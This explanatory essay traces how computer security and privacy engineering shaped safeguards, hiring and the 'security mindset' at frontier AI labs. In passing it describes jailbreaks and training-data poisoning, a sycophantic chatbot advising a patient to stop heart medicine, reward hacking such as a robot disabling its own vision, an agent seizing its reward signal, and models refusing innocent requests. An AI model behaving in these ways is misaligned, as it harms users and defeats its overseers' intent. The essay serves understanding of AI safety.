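# How security and privacy engineering shaped safeguards at frontier AI labs

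## Safety, security and privacy as separate engineering traditions

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their safeguards, the measures that make bad behavior by a model or its users less likely or less harmful, came from outside AI. Computer security supplied threat models (written statements of who might attack a system and how), red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weak points) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Privacy engineering supplied mathematical limits on what a computation can reveal about a person.

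A lab that borrows a method also borrows some assumptions about what can go wrong. Security engineers expect an attacker, but an AI model can do harm without one, for instance because its training rewarded the wrong thing. We therefore need to examine both what the labs gained from these traditions and what became harder for them to see. We define the terms first because engineers in neighboring fields use "safe" and "secure" to mean quite different things.

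### What counts as success

Safety engineers try to keep a product's risk at a level people will accept. The standard definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where what is tolerable depends on society's current values. A safe product may therefore still hurt somebody. The guide recommends the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because buyers may take the word "safety" as a promise that they can't be hurt.

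Safety engineers list a product's likely users, its intended use and its foreseeable misuse, then the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal. They estimate the risk from each hazard and reduce any that is above the tolerable level. To reduce a risk, they change the design if they can, add guards if they can't, and rely on warnings last, because guards can fail and users can ignore instructions. They repeat the process until the remaining risk is tolerable across the product's whole life.

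Security engineers start from a policy, or a rule about who may do what, and an adversary who deliberately looks for a way to make the system fail. A bank's policy might require two managers to approve any large transfer. The system is secure if no dishonest clerk or outside thief can bypass that rule. Most security policies protect confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter it without permission) or availability (it is there when someone needs it).

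An adversary changes the arithmetic. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, describe many safety problems as minimizing risk over a fairly stable range of natural conditions, and security problems as games against an opponent who adapts. In symbols:

$$\text{safety: } \min_d \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[h(d,x)] \qquad\qquad \text{security: } \min_d \; \max_{x \in A} \; h(d,x)$$

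Here $d$ is the design, $x$ is a situation the system encounters, and $h$ is the resulting harm. $D$ is the distribution of situations in ordinary use, and $A$ is the set of situations an adversary can bring about. Suppose a chatbot fails badly on one phrasing that turns up once in a million ordinary conversations. The failure barely changes the average on the left, but an adversary who finds the phrasing will use it every time.

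The same event can be a success by one measure and a failure by the other. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. When researchers first published jailbreaks of chatbots, critics replied that the resulting bomb-making instructions were too naive to help anyone. That was a fair judgment about harm, but to a security engineer the guardrail had failed regardless of what the model produced. Qi and colleagues thought the security view worth keeping because models would grow more capable. Later events have supported them, as several developers have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

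Privacy engineers limit both what a system lets anyone learn about people and the problems that result. *An Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management in Federal Systems* (Brooks, Garcia and colleagues, 2017), written for NIST, the US standards agency, defines the aim as freedom from conditions that create problems for individuals, with unacceptable consequences, when a system processes information about them. Its example is the smart electricity meter, which can record a household's consumption in enough detail to show when the house is empty and which appliances the family runs. Some communities resisted the meters, mostly because of what the utility itself would know rather than for fear of hackers.

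In that example, nobody breaks in. The utility collects only the data it has authority to collect, and the harm is a byproduct. Brooks and colleagues contrast this with the security model of risk, which centers on unauthorized activity. They want people to be able to predict how a system handles data, operators to be able to correct or delete records, and systems to tie data to individuals no more than the task requires. A system could keep out every intruder and still meet none of these goals. Privacy engineers therefore already had an account of how harm can occur when everyone follows the rules, which security engineers mostly lacked.

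*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the clearest distinction between safety and security for AI, based on intent. Safety concerns unintended harm from bugs, gaps in the training data or misaligned objectives, while security concerns deliberate attack. The paper illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes it on arrival, and if static on the line has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But an attacker, Eve, can rewrite the message without Bob noticing, because anyone can compute a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect the change, Alice needs to attach a message authentication code, which requires a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

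Writers divide safety from security in different ways. Qi and colleagues distinguish them partly by what they protect, with safety protecting the world from harm by the system and security protecting the system from outside threats. By that definition, when a hacked self-driving car hits someone, a security failure has become a safety failure. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD guest post that reflects only its authors' views, allows that security may be a branch of safety that accounts for malicious actors. Some security writers instead treat safety as a branch of security.

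Institutions also treat safety and security separately. States negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and the laws and information-sharing for each field also developed apart. In AI, the US National Science Foundation funded a program on safe learning systems that excluded work on securing them against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work in a separate program.

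### How a lab builds a model, and where safeguards sit

A lab begins by gathering data, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and some of the harmful material. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns general patterns, which are stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In post-training, developers shape its behavior with example answers and with rewards, often for outputs that human raters prefer. They also train it to refuse harmful requests. They alternate training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities to find out whether the model needs further safeguards, and red teams then check whether those safeguards hold. For release, the lab builds the model into a product, often with separate filters on inputs and outputs. It may restrict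 the riskiest abilities to vetted users, and it monitors use afterwards. Throughout the process, ordinary computer security should keep thieves from copying the weights. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this approach defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards at several stages so that the failure of any one does less damage.

### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

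Early writing on AI safety deliberately left out attackers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the field's best-known early research agenda, covers accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behavior that can arise from poor design of an AI system. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

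"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective. A designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so that the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Or the objective may be right but the learning process flawed, because the training data were poor or the system met conditions unlike those it trained on. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its own vision so that it finds none, or cover them with something it can't see through. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend, without any attacker being involved.

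Near its end, the paper lists privacy and security among related problems outside its scope, alongside fairness, transparency and policy. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues also distinguished security from abuse, a distinction that later writers often blur. They used "security" for attacks on a legitimate system, such as a criminal fooling a face recognizer, and "abuse" for attacks with a system that the criminal controls, such as a model trained to break into websites. They supported work on all of these problems and expected the topics to overlap.

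Abuse is now usually called misuse, meaning harm that a person causes by using a model for a bad end. The term is broader in product safety, where ISO/IEC count a child's predictable mishandling of an appliance as misuse. Misalignment means that a model's goals or behavior differ from what its developers and users intend, whether or not anyone attacks it. Most of the accidents of 2016 would now be called misalignment.

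Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, go further and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think better-chosen techniques could in principle avoid the tradeoff.

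The vocabulary of security has since moved into AI safety, as Google DeepMind's classification of risks shows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by what drives them. In misuse, "the user is an adversary". In misalignment, "the AI is an adversary", which the paper defines as the system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. If the system did not know that its output would cause harm, the paper calls this a mistake, recommends standard safety engineering such as testing, and leaves it out of scope. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training, so the misalignment category is broader than the word "adversary" suggests, but the label still casts the AI as the opponent.

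### One dangerous answer and its possible causes

Suppose a chatbot tells someone it is fine to stop taking a prescribed heart medicine. Its words could be identical in each of the cases below.

Perhaps a user tricked the model by framing the request as a role-play, which got past its training to give warnings. This is a jailbreak, and it is a security problem because an adversary has broken a rule. The lab can respond by blocking the trick, watching for variants and hiring people to find the next one. Even here, intent can be hard to judge. Rescorla (2026) points out in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives people a reason to rephrase and try again. A worried patient who does this may send much the same text as an attacker.

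The bad advice could also come from poisoned training data, if someone planted false medical pages where the lab's data collectors would find them. Security engineers are responsible for this case too, as an attack on the integrity of the data. Unlike in the jailbreak, the attacker may have left months earlier, and the person who gets the bad advice has done nothing unusual. If a careless website owner had published the same false pages, the case would belong to safety, which is where Lin and colleagues put wrong medical advice that stems from limits in the training data. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that removes ordinary junk works like Alice's checksum, and a saboteur can write pages that pass it.

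Another possible explanation is that training made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter or agree at the expense of truth. Raters comparing pairs of replies may have preferred the reassuring one to the one that told them to call a doctor often enough that post-training pushed the model toward reassurance. When a patient then writes that they feel fine and would like to stop the tablets, the model agrees.

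This case fits security engineering least well. No one broke in or altered the weights or data, and the user asked an ordinary question in good faith. There is no specific trick to block, because the failure can be triggered by any conversation in which the truth is unwelcome. Stronger encryption would not help, because the message reached the user intact and its content was wrong.

Security methods can still help when there is no attacker. A filter that checks medical answers before they reach the patient works regardless of why an answer is bad. But someone has to think of building the filter, and a team that starts by listing attackers may never consider a patient who feels fine. A focus on attackers can also cause problems after the harm is done. The OECD guest post warns that when security professionals demand detailed documentation of an attack for incidents that had no attacker, they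 risk obscuring what matters about those incidents. One of its examples is a voice assistant that recommended a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old, where there was no exploit to record.

By the definitions above, the flattering chatbot belongs to safety engineering, and the order of remedies carries over well: changing what training rewards comes first, then adding filters, and finally printing a disclaimer. But the fit is loose, because safety engineers work from a list of hazards and foreseeable uses, and people bring almost anything to a chatbot. Rescorla adds that no one can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very close to its training examples, so a model that passes its tests may still misbehave later.

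## Who moved from security and privacy work into the AI labs

Quite a few security and privacy engineers took jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some now hold senior posts. The timing suggests that these hires only partly explain how security and privacy methods reached the frontier labs. Large labs were already running red teams, and researchers had already proposed bounties and audits, years before most of the best-known hires.

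### Who went where

A chief information security officer (CISO) defends the company itself, including its networks, buildings and model weights. Anthropic's first CISO was Jason Clinton, who joined from Google in April 2023. According to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, a conference biography, he had most recently led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser. There he defended against "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded intruders such as state hacking groups. Vitaly Gudanets has since become CISO, and Clinton has stayed on as deputy. Hill, in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*, reports that Gudanets had been CISO at Netflix for nearly four years. The Billington CyberSecurity Summit says he started that job in November 2021, and Hill places his move to Anthropic after May 2025.

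Two people have been called OpenAI's "first" security hire, because they were hired for different jobs. Ari Herbert-Voss joined in 2019 to do research. As a teenager he had hung around online hacker circles until friends "started getting arrested", and he later studied machine learning at Harvard. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, he thought it changed the economics of a hacking campaign. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, reports that he sent some hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jack Clark, then head of policy. Both told him they were concerned about misuse and asked him to join.

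Matt Knight joined OpenAI in 2020 and announced his departure in January 2026. Storyboard18 calls him the company's first security hire. In a 2024 interview on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, he describes getting into security by accident. He was an electrical engineer who needed an expensive instrument for examining radio signals, so he built one from free software and cheap hardware. He then found that he could record a signal and play it back, and that many devices would accept the copy as genuine.

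Google DeepMind has its own security and privacy teams, including a research team for privacy and security and another for privacy and technical compliance. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind has a new head of security* reported the appointment of Ben Laurie, a veteran Google engineer, in July 2016. John "Four" Flynn has run security since May 2024, after senior jobs at Facebook, Uber and Amazon. He told SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* that he had taught himself much of what he knows about AI on the side. Some apparent arrivals may only reflect a reorganization. Bursztein, a security researcher who joined Google in 2011, gives his first year at DeepMind as 2023, the year Google merged its Brain division into it.

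Nicholas Carlini and Christopher Choquette-Choo had each done security research inside AI labs for years before moving to another lab, so neither move brought that research in from outside. Carlini had studied attacks on machine learning at Google since 2018, and in March 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic (Carlini, 2025, *Career Update*). Choquette-Choo left DeepMind's privacy and security research team for OpenAI, though neither he nor OpenAI seems to have published the date. *Christopher Choquette Choo*, a profile by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him on OpenAI's alignment team. His interests there still include privacy and security harms and memorization, in which a model stores training text closely enough that someone can extract it.

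The remaining three are professors. In a December 2023 talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (Madry, 2023), Aleksander Madry of MIT, known for research on making models withstand hostile inputs, described the new Preparedness team he was building at OpenAI. The company reassigned him in mid-2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, whose team showed in 2023 that an automated search could find ways past chatbots' safeguards, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), but he remained a professor. Barak, a Harvard theorist who has worked on cryptography, joined OpenAI's alignment team in January 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Boaz Barak*. He has divided his time between Harvard and OpenAI since the fall of 2025.

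| Name | Earlier post | Date of move | Work at the lab | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Laurie | Google software engineer | July 2016 | Head of security and transparency, DeepMind | Business Insider |
| Ari Herbert-Voss | Doctoral student in machine learning, Harvard | 2019 | Security research, OpenAI | Goldman |
| Matt Knight | Security engineer; co-founder of Agitator, a security research company | 2020 | Built OpenAI's security, privacy and IT programs | OpenSSF |
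| Jason Clinton | Chrome infrastructure security, Google | April 2023 | First CISO, now deputy CISO, Anthropic | Databricks |
| Aleksander Madry | Professor, MIT | In post by December 2023 | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI, until mid-2024 | Madry; SiliconANGLE |
| Boaz Barak | Professor, Harvard | January 2024 | Alignment team, OpenAI | *Boaz Barak* |
| John Flynn | Former CISO at Amazon and Uber | May 2024 | Vice president of security, Google DeepMind | SecurityWeek |
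| Zico Kolter | Professor, Carnegie Mellon (continuing) | August 2024 | Board member, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Nicholas Carlini | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Announced March 2025 | Research on attacks against models, Anthropic | Carlini |
| Vitaly Gudanets | CISO, Netflix | 2025, after May | CISO, Anthropic | Hill |
| Christopher Choquette-Choo | Privacy and security research, Google DeepMind | Not published | Alignment team, OpenAI | MATS |

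This list covers only prominent people, so its proportions mean little. Still, the five who came from corporate security or software engineering (Laurie, Knight, Clinton, Flynn and Gudanets) took jobs protecting the company and its data. That work matters a great deal if someone tries to steal the model weights, but it has much less to do with whether a chatbot gives a patient bad advice. The people on the list who work on model behavior came mostly from universities or other AI labs and had studied machine learning for years.

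### Why Carlini left Google

Carlini is the only one of the eleven to have published a long account of changing labs. He believes research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in little time and nobody will work it all out alone. He also thinks scientific papers should be free of publicity and legal hedging. He writes that DeepMind's leadership shared neither belief, that getting a paper approved had become considerably harder since he joined, and that he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules.

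Carlini's account is one side of a dispute. Outsiders can't check his detailed complaints because he shared them with colleagues but left them out of the public version. He criticizes the leadership and praises his colleagues and immediate managers.

Several funders were interested in a security nonprofit he might have started, and he briefly considered a university job. He chose Anthropic mainly because someone inside a company that trains large models can influence their design before release. He also spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from the co-founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they shared his view of publication: Anthropic would keep its methods for training better models private but publish what it learned about making models safe. He committed to only one year and warned readers, "Never trust a company completely." He also admitted that he had received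 some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances.

Carlini joined Anthropic partly because he believed it already favored open safety research. If he was right, his move is only weak evidence that hires change a lab's practices, since researchers may instead join labs that already agree with them.

### What the labs advertise for

Job advertisements show what managers were looking for. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* seeks someone to build systems that detect dangerous uses of its models without exposing users' data. These aims conflict because a lab that searches for people making malware or weapons has to inspect everyone else's conversations too. OpenAI's answer is automated detection that an auditor can check, with people reading as little as possible.

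It lists cryptography and security among the suitable doctorates for this job. Applicants should be proficient in at least one of several areas, including privacy-preserving computation, machine learning safety and designing systems "under adversarial threat models". Privacy-preserving computation covers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result. Security and privacy skills therefore count, but an applicant could qualify through alignment work alone. The harms to be detected also include suicide and self-harm, where the user is usually in distress rather than attacking the system.

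OpenAI put even less weight on a security background when it advertised for a researcher on frontier cybersecurity risks. It wanted experience with deep learning and with large-scale safeguards against abuse, but listed background knowledge of cybersecurity as only "nice to have". Apparently the company would rather teach security to a machine learning researcher than teach machine learning to a security specialist.

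Google DeepMind asked for more experience in privacy than in AI when it advertised for a *Privacy Engineering Lead, Generative AI Privacy & Security*. The posting, which closed to applicants in February 2026, required at least ten years of privacy engineering and five of work with AI products. The company would accept a law degree. The person hired would work with lawyers, interpret new regulations and turn them into technical standards.

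OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness in December 2025 attracted more attention, partly because of the salary of $550,000 plus equity. The job includes developing threat models, testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding when a release needs more safeguards, tasks that come largely from security. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI wanted experience in large-scale technical systems, security, risk analysis or safety governance. A career security engineer could have fitted that description, but the company hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

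### Hires, papers and outside pressure

A lab may adopt a practice because a new employee brings it, because people there read a proposal and like it, or because a customer or government insists. Showing that a hire made the difference would require evidence that the practice was absent before the person came and present soon afterwards, and ideally a similar lab that had neither the hire nor the practice. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but the rough chronology counts against the idea that the labs' CISOs introduced red teaming.

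Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, led two reports that recommended borrowing methods from computer security, the second while he was at OpenAI. The first, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), called for "learning from and with the cybersecurity community". It suggested exploring red teaming, mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly, and responsible disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw warns the maker before telling the public.

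*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made the advice more concrete. By then, more than eighty AI organizations had published ethical principles that nobody could enforce, and Brundage and his colleagues looked for ways a developer could back up its promises with evidence. Their ten recommendations included outside audits, red team exercises, and "bias and safety bounties" modeled on software companies' bug bounties. They also wanted developers to share tools for privacy-preserving machine learning and more information about incidents.

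Brundage and colleagues reported in April 2020 that a growing number of industry labs had dedicated red teams, though few AI developers had expertise in threat modeling or in attacks on machine learning. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) found that red teams were still becoming more common in December 2021, mostly inside large industry and government labs. So the practice was established in the industry at least three years before Clinton joined Anthropic, and four before Flynn joined DeepMind. The 2020 report wasn't the source of the red teams it described, although it may have encouraged others. The case that it influenced bounties is stronger, because Brundage and colleagues complained that outsiders had no formal process for reporting bias and safety problems and asked developers to try one.

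Even this chronology doesn't clearly show whether the idea reached the labs through papers or people, and the question makes little sense when a lab's own staff helped write the proposal. Ten of the report's 59 authors, including Clark and Herbert-Voss, gave OpenAI as an affiliation. Laurie, who had been DeepMind's head of security four years earlier, gave Google Research.

Herbert-Voss is the best candidate for someone hired before the practice began, because he joined OpenAI a year before the report. But by his own account, Altman and Clark were already concerned about misuse when they recruited him, and he could supply the expertise to address it.

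Madry's team is better evidence of one person's influence. In his talk he named "paranoia" as a guiding principle, meaning a constant search for dangers nobody had thought to test for. He wanted safety drills, outside audits, and tighter security before a model became worth stealing. These ideas are all familiar in security engineering. But even here the credit is shared, because he said the whole company had helped shape the policy document his team was finishing.

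Madry's sketch of how OpenAI divided the work shows how far the attacker's point of view had spread by the end of 2023. Safety Systems dealt with bad people exploiting OpenAI's products, Superalignment worried about bad AIs harming people, and Madry's own Preparedness team took "bad people doing bad things with AI". Every description involves a bad actor, so a model that flatters a well-meaning patient into stopping their medicine has no obvious place in any of them. Madry was giving a short, jokey talk, so his categories may have been neater than the teams' real work.

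Outside pressure is easiest to see in privacy. DeepMind hired Laurie in 2016, after campaigners attacked the company over an agreement that gave it a large amount of patient data from Britain's National Health Service. Business Insider thought the company had probably hired him to help with such partnerships. An unnamed person in the industry guessed that the motive was "signaling rather than conviction". The order of events suggests that the criticism helped create the job.

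Regulators and customers have also given the labs a reason to pay for more recent work by privacy and security experts. Christopher A. Choquette-Choo says on his personal website that his privacy and security tests at Google helped the company meet compliance requirements and cleared the way for model releases, including versions of Gemini. In its job listing *Research Engineer, Privacy*, OpenAI seeks someone who can turn changing regulations into technical safeguards. When Dane Stuckey left the data analytics company Palantir to become OpenAI's chief information security officer, he spoke of meeting "the highest standards for compliance, trust, and security" and of protecting hundreds of millions of users, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*.

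### The other communities that supplied safety staff

Many of the people who built the labs' safeguards never worked in security. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied one of the largest groups from other backgrounds, in research Ahmed presented at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and out of concern about risks to humanity's survival. Its members meet on online forums, advise each other on careers, forecast AI progress and hold prize competitions for research. Many then go to work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, and take the community's ideas with them.

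Ahmed and colleagues write as critics in a 2024 special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) discussed the special issue with its editors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar worry, arguing that researchers concerned about existential risk built their own intellectual world and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. Madry complained in his talk that the study of catastrophic AI risk still had rather little science in it, and he supported creating a peer-reviewed conference.

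The effective altruism community also influences the documents that security staff work on. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist prominent in effective altruism and a former OpenAI board member, was helping with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2025. The policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic requires as its models become more capable. It also appears in Clinton's biography, because his security organization has to uphold it. The policy thus drew on both Karnofsky's ideas about risk and Clinton's experience of state hackers as a browser engineer, and it would be hard to say from outside which mattered more.

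Alignment research has its own career path. Sam Toyer earned a doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell and joined OpenAI's model safety team, according to CHAI's *Sam Toyer*. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic in May 2024 to continue the same work. OpenAI dissolved the team after the two resigned, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized" there.

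Content moderators, who decide what social media sites should remove, are the group most easily left out of histories of AI safety. Their job exposes them to a great deal of violent and abusive material. *AURA* (2024), a study of this work, found that it overlaps with data labeling and with red teaming AI models, which was then emerging as a job. Its participants said that companies tend not to notice red teamers until a model produces something harmful. Moderators who try to provoke vile answers from a chatbot and people paid to break into computer networks are both called red teamers, but their skills differ. The moderators' skills come from years of seeing what ordinary users post.

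No lab appears to publish a count of its safety staff by professional background, so outsiders can't tell what share came from security, alignment research or moderation. The closest thing to a roster is the membership of the safety and security committee that OpenAI's board formed in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) listed the committee's five technical members as the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, and the chief scientist. The company also retained two former government cybersecurity officials as advisers, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the committee in June. Kolter now chairs it. One of its newer members, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

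## The security mindset and its fit with alignment

A lab that hires from computer security is partly hiring for a way of thinking that security engineers call the security mindset. Alignment writers have adopted it too, but still disagree about whether it suits a problem that may have no attacker.

### Looking for ways things fail

The usual definition of the security mindset comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to mail in for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. When he learned of SmartWater, a traceable liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he saw that he could paint his own on someone else's valuables and then call the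 police to claim them.

Bruce Schneier writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves "thinking about how things can be made to fail". He suspects that teaching someone cryptography or safecracking is much easier than teaching this habit.

Readers objected within hours that good engineers study failure too. One of them, Pat Cahalan, proposed a better distinction, that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security people consider failures that somebody causes on purpose. Cahalan added that unintelligent failures are often far more common, so it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. Another reader, Petréa Mitchell, thought that for many programs it makes little difference whether you ask how a user could do damage by accident or how someone could break the program deliberately.

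If Mitchell is right, imagining an attacker is mainly a way to find flaws, and it should work even where no attacker exists. It doesn't always work, because someone looking for ways to trick a chatbot can easily miss that the chatbot flatters an honest patient.

### Ordinary paranoia and fewer assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to bring Schneier's idea into alignment. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, he splits it into two skills. The easier one, ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each of them, and the harder one is designing a system whose safety depends on as few assumptions as possible.

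His main example is a computer that stores passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that a thief will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. He could go on to hide seven keys in seven places. Suppose a thief has a one-in-ten chance of finding each key. If those chances were independent, the risk of losing all seven would be tiny:

$$P(\text{all seven}) = 0.1^7 = 10^{-7}$$

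Hidden keys aren't independent barriers, because a thief who finds a way to read the whole disk gets every key at once. If there is a 1% chance of that, no number of hidden keys will bring the risk below 1%. The code written to hide the keys may even contain the bug that lets the thief in.

The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still can't log in, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read it. Yudkowsky would protect the file anyway, in case the hash function turns out to be weak.

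Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* illustrates the same point. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered it and began receiving bounced messages, some with bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. An ordinary paranoid would try to estimate how likely that was, but a designer with the harder skill would avoid needing the estimate by using an address the company controls.

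Yudkowsky applied this to AI when someone told him that a system was unlikely to improve itself very quickly. He replied that a designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement, stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it, and wait for approval before using any new ability. This design removes an assumption about speed but adds the assumption that the measurement still works as the system changes. Alignment researchers have nothing as well studied as a hash function from which to build that measurement.

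Security practitioners have met the same problem in more ordinary forms. In *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022), who had worked in both attack and defense since 2000, describes a client that failed the same test every year because its website let attackers insert their own code into pages. The client kept writing filters to block the latest attack, but elspood always found others that got through. The real fix was to change how the site encoded its output, so that browsers would treat the inserted code as harmless text. Even so, elspood recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the industry had to see many of them before it understood the fix.

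After years of trying to make whole classes of flaws impossible, elspood found scalable solutions for only about 80% of web vulnerabilities. Many of these solutions took dangerous tools away from programmers, and AI researchers might not accept similar restrictions. If people with decades of examples could do no better, alignment researchers can't expect to prevent most failures by design soon.

Yudkowsky also thinks a company can't add the mindset late. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), he invents a startup that plans to think about security once its trading drones work. An investor suggests appointing an adviser. The security professional answers that an adviser who must win every argument will change almost nothing, and that someone with the mindset needs to be a co-founder. She puts the odds against the project at a million to one. Good advice might make its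 odds of success five times better, but they would still be 200,000 to one against. A project that starts with a 15% chance would gain far more from the same improvement:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times 5 \approx 0.88, \qquad \frac{0.88}{1 + 0.88} \approx 47\%$$

Yudkowsky invented these odds and offers no data on real projects. elspood's experience supports him a little, since the best predictor of an organization's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders backed security work. By Yudkowsky's standard, a security chief who defends the network but has no say over training would do little for alignment, however senior.

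### One design that works, or one that survives every attack

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site that explained alignment and mathematics, compares the two kinds of engineering using logic. Let $W(d)$ mean that design $d$ works, and $S(d,a)$ that design $d$ survives attack $a$:

$$\text{ordinary engineering: } \exists d \; W(d) \qquad\qquad \text{security: } \exists d \; \forall a \; S(d,a)$$

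An ordinary engineer needs to find one design that works, while a security engineer needs one that survives every attack an opponent could think of. Logicians call statements of these two forms $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, and Arbital uses the terms as a metaphor. The second requirement is harder to meet and harder to verify. A bridge that stands up shows that its design works, but a thousand failed attacks don't show that a system is secure, because the next one might succeed.

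The contrast is slightly overstated, since bridges also have to survive every storm. But engineers know roughly how strong the wind will be and can add a safety margin, and wind, unlike an attacker, doesn't target the weakest bolt.

Arbital concludes that designers should presume every scheme, including their own, is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. They should also distrust complexity. In 1926 the makers of the German Enigma cipher machine added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels to scramble it further. As a side effect, no letter could be encoded as itself, which greatly helped the codebreakers.

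The article's AI examples concern systems that fail without an attacker, by pursuing exactly the goal their designers specified. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal, and Hutter imagined that its programmers would control the signal. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing what it observes would take up science and art. Such an AI could score much better by building devices that encrypt endless zeros and then reveal the key, since the data would look random and then shrink to almost nothing.

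Unlike ordinary security, Arbital's approach relies first on building an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. Strong containment is only a backup because, according to Arbital, people probably couldn't reliably contain an AI much smarter than they are.

### The argument for transfer

The case for bringing the security mindset into alignment can be set out in three steps.

1. Training searches hard for whatever scores well.
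2. A hard search finds flaws as an attacker does, even if nothing in it is hostile.
3. Therefore designers should presume that a training method will fail until it has survived serious attempts to break it.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, published the best-known objection in 2023. He argued that security is hard because attackers adapt. A defense that stops 99% of new attacks today will soon stop almost none, because attackers will concentrate on whatever still works. But a training method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time won't become less effective with use, because the training algorithm isn't "thinking back", the phrase both sides came to use for studying a method and planning around it.

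Pope also warned against borrowing intuitions from other fields, since neural networks often tolerate rearrangements that would ruin a rocket or a cipher. He jokingly imagined a parenting book based on the security mindset, and one critic replied that he should look into childproofing.

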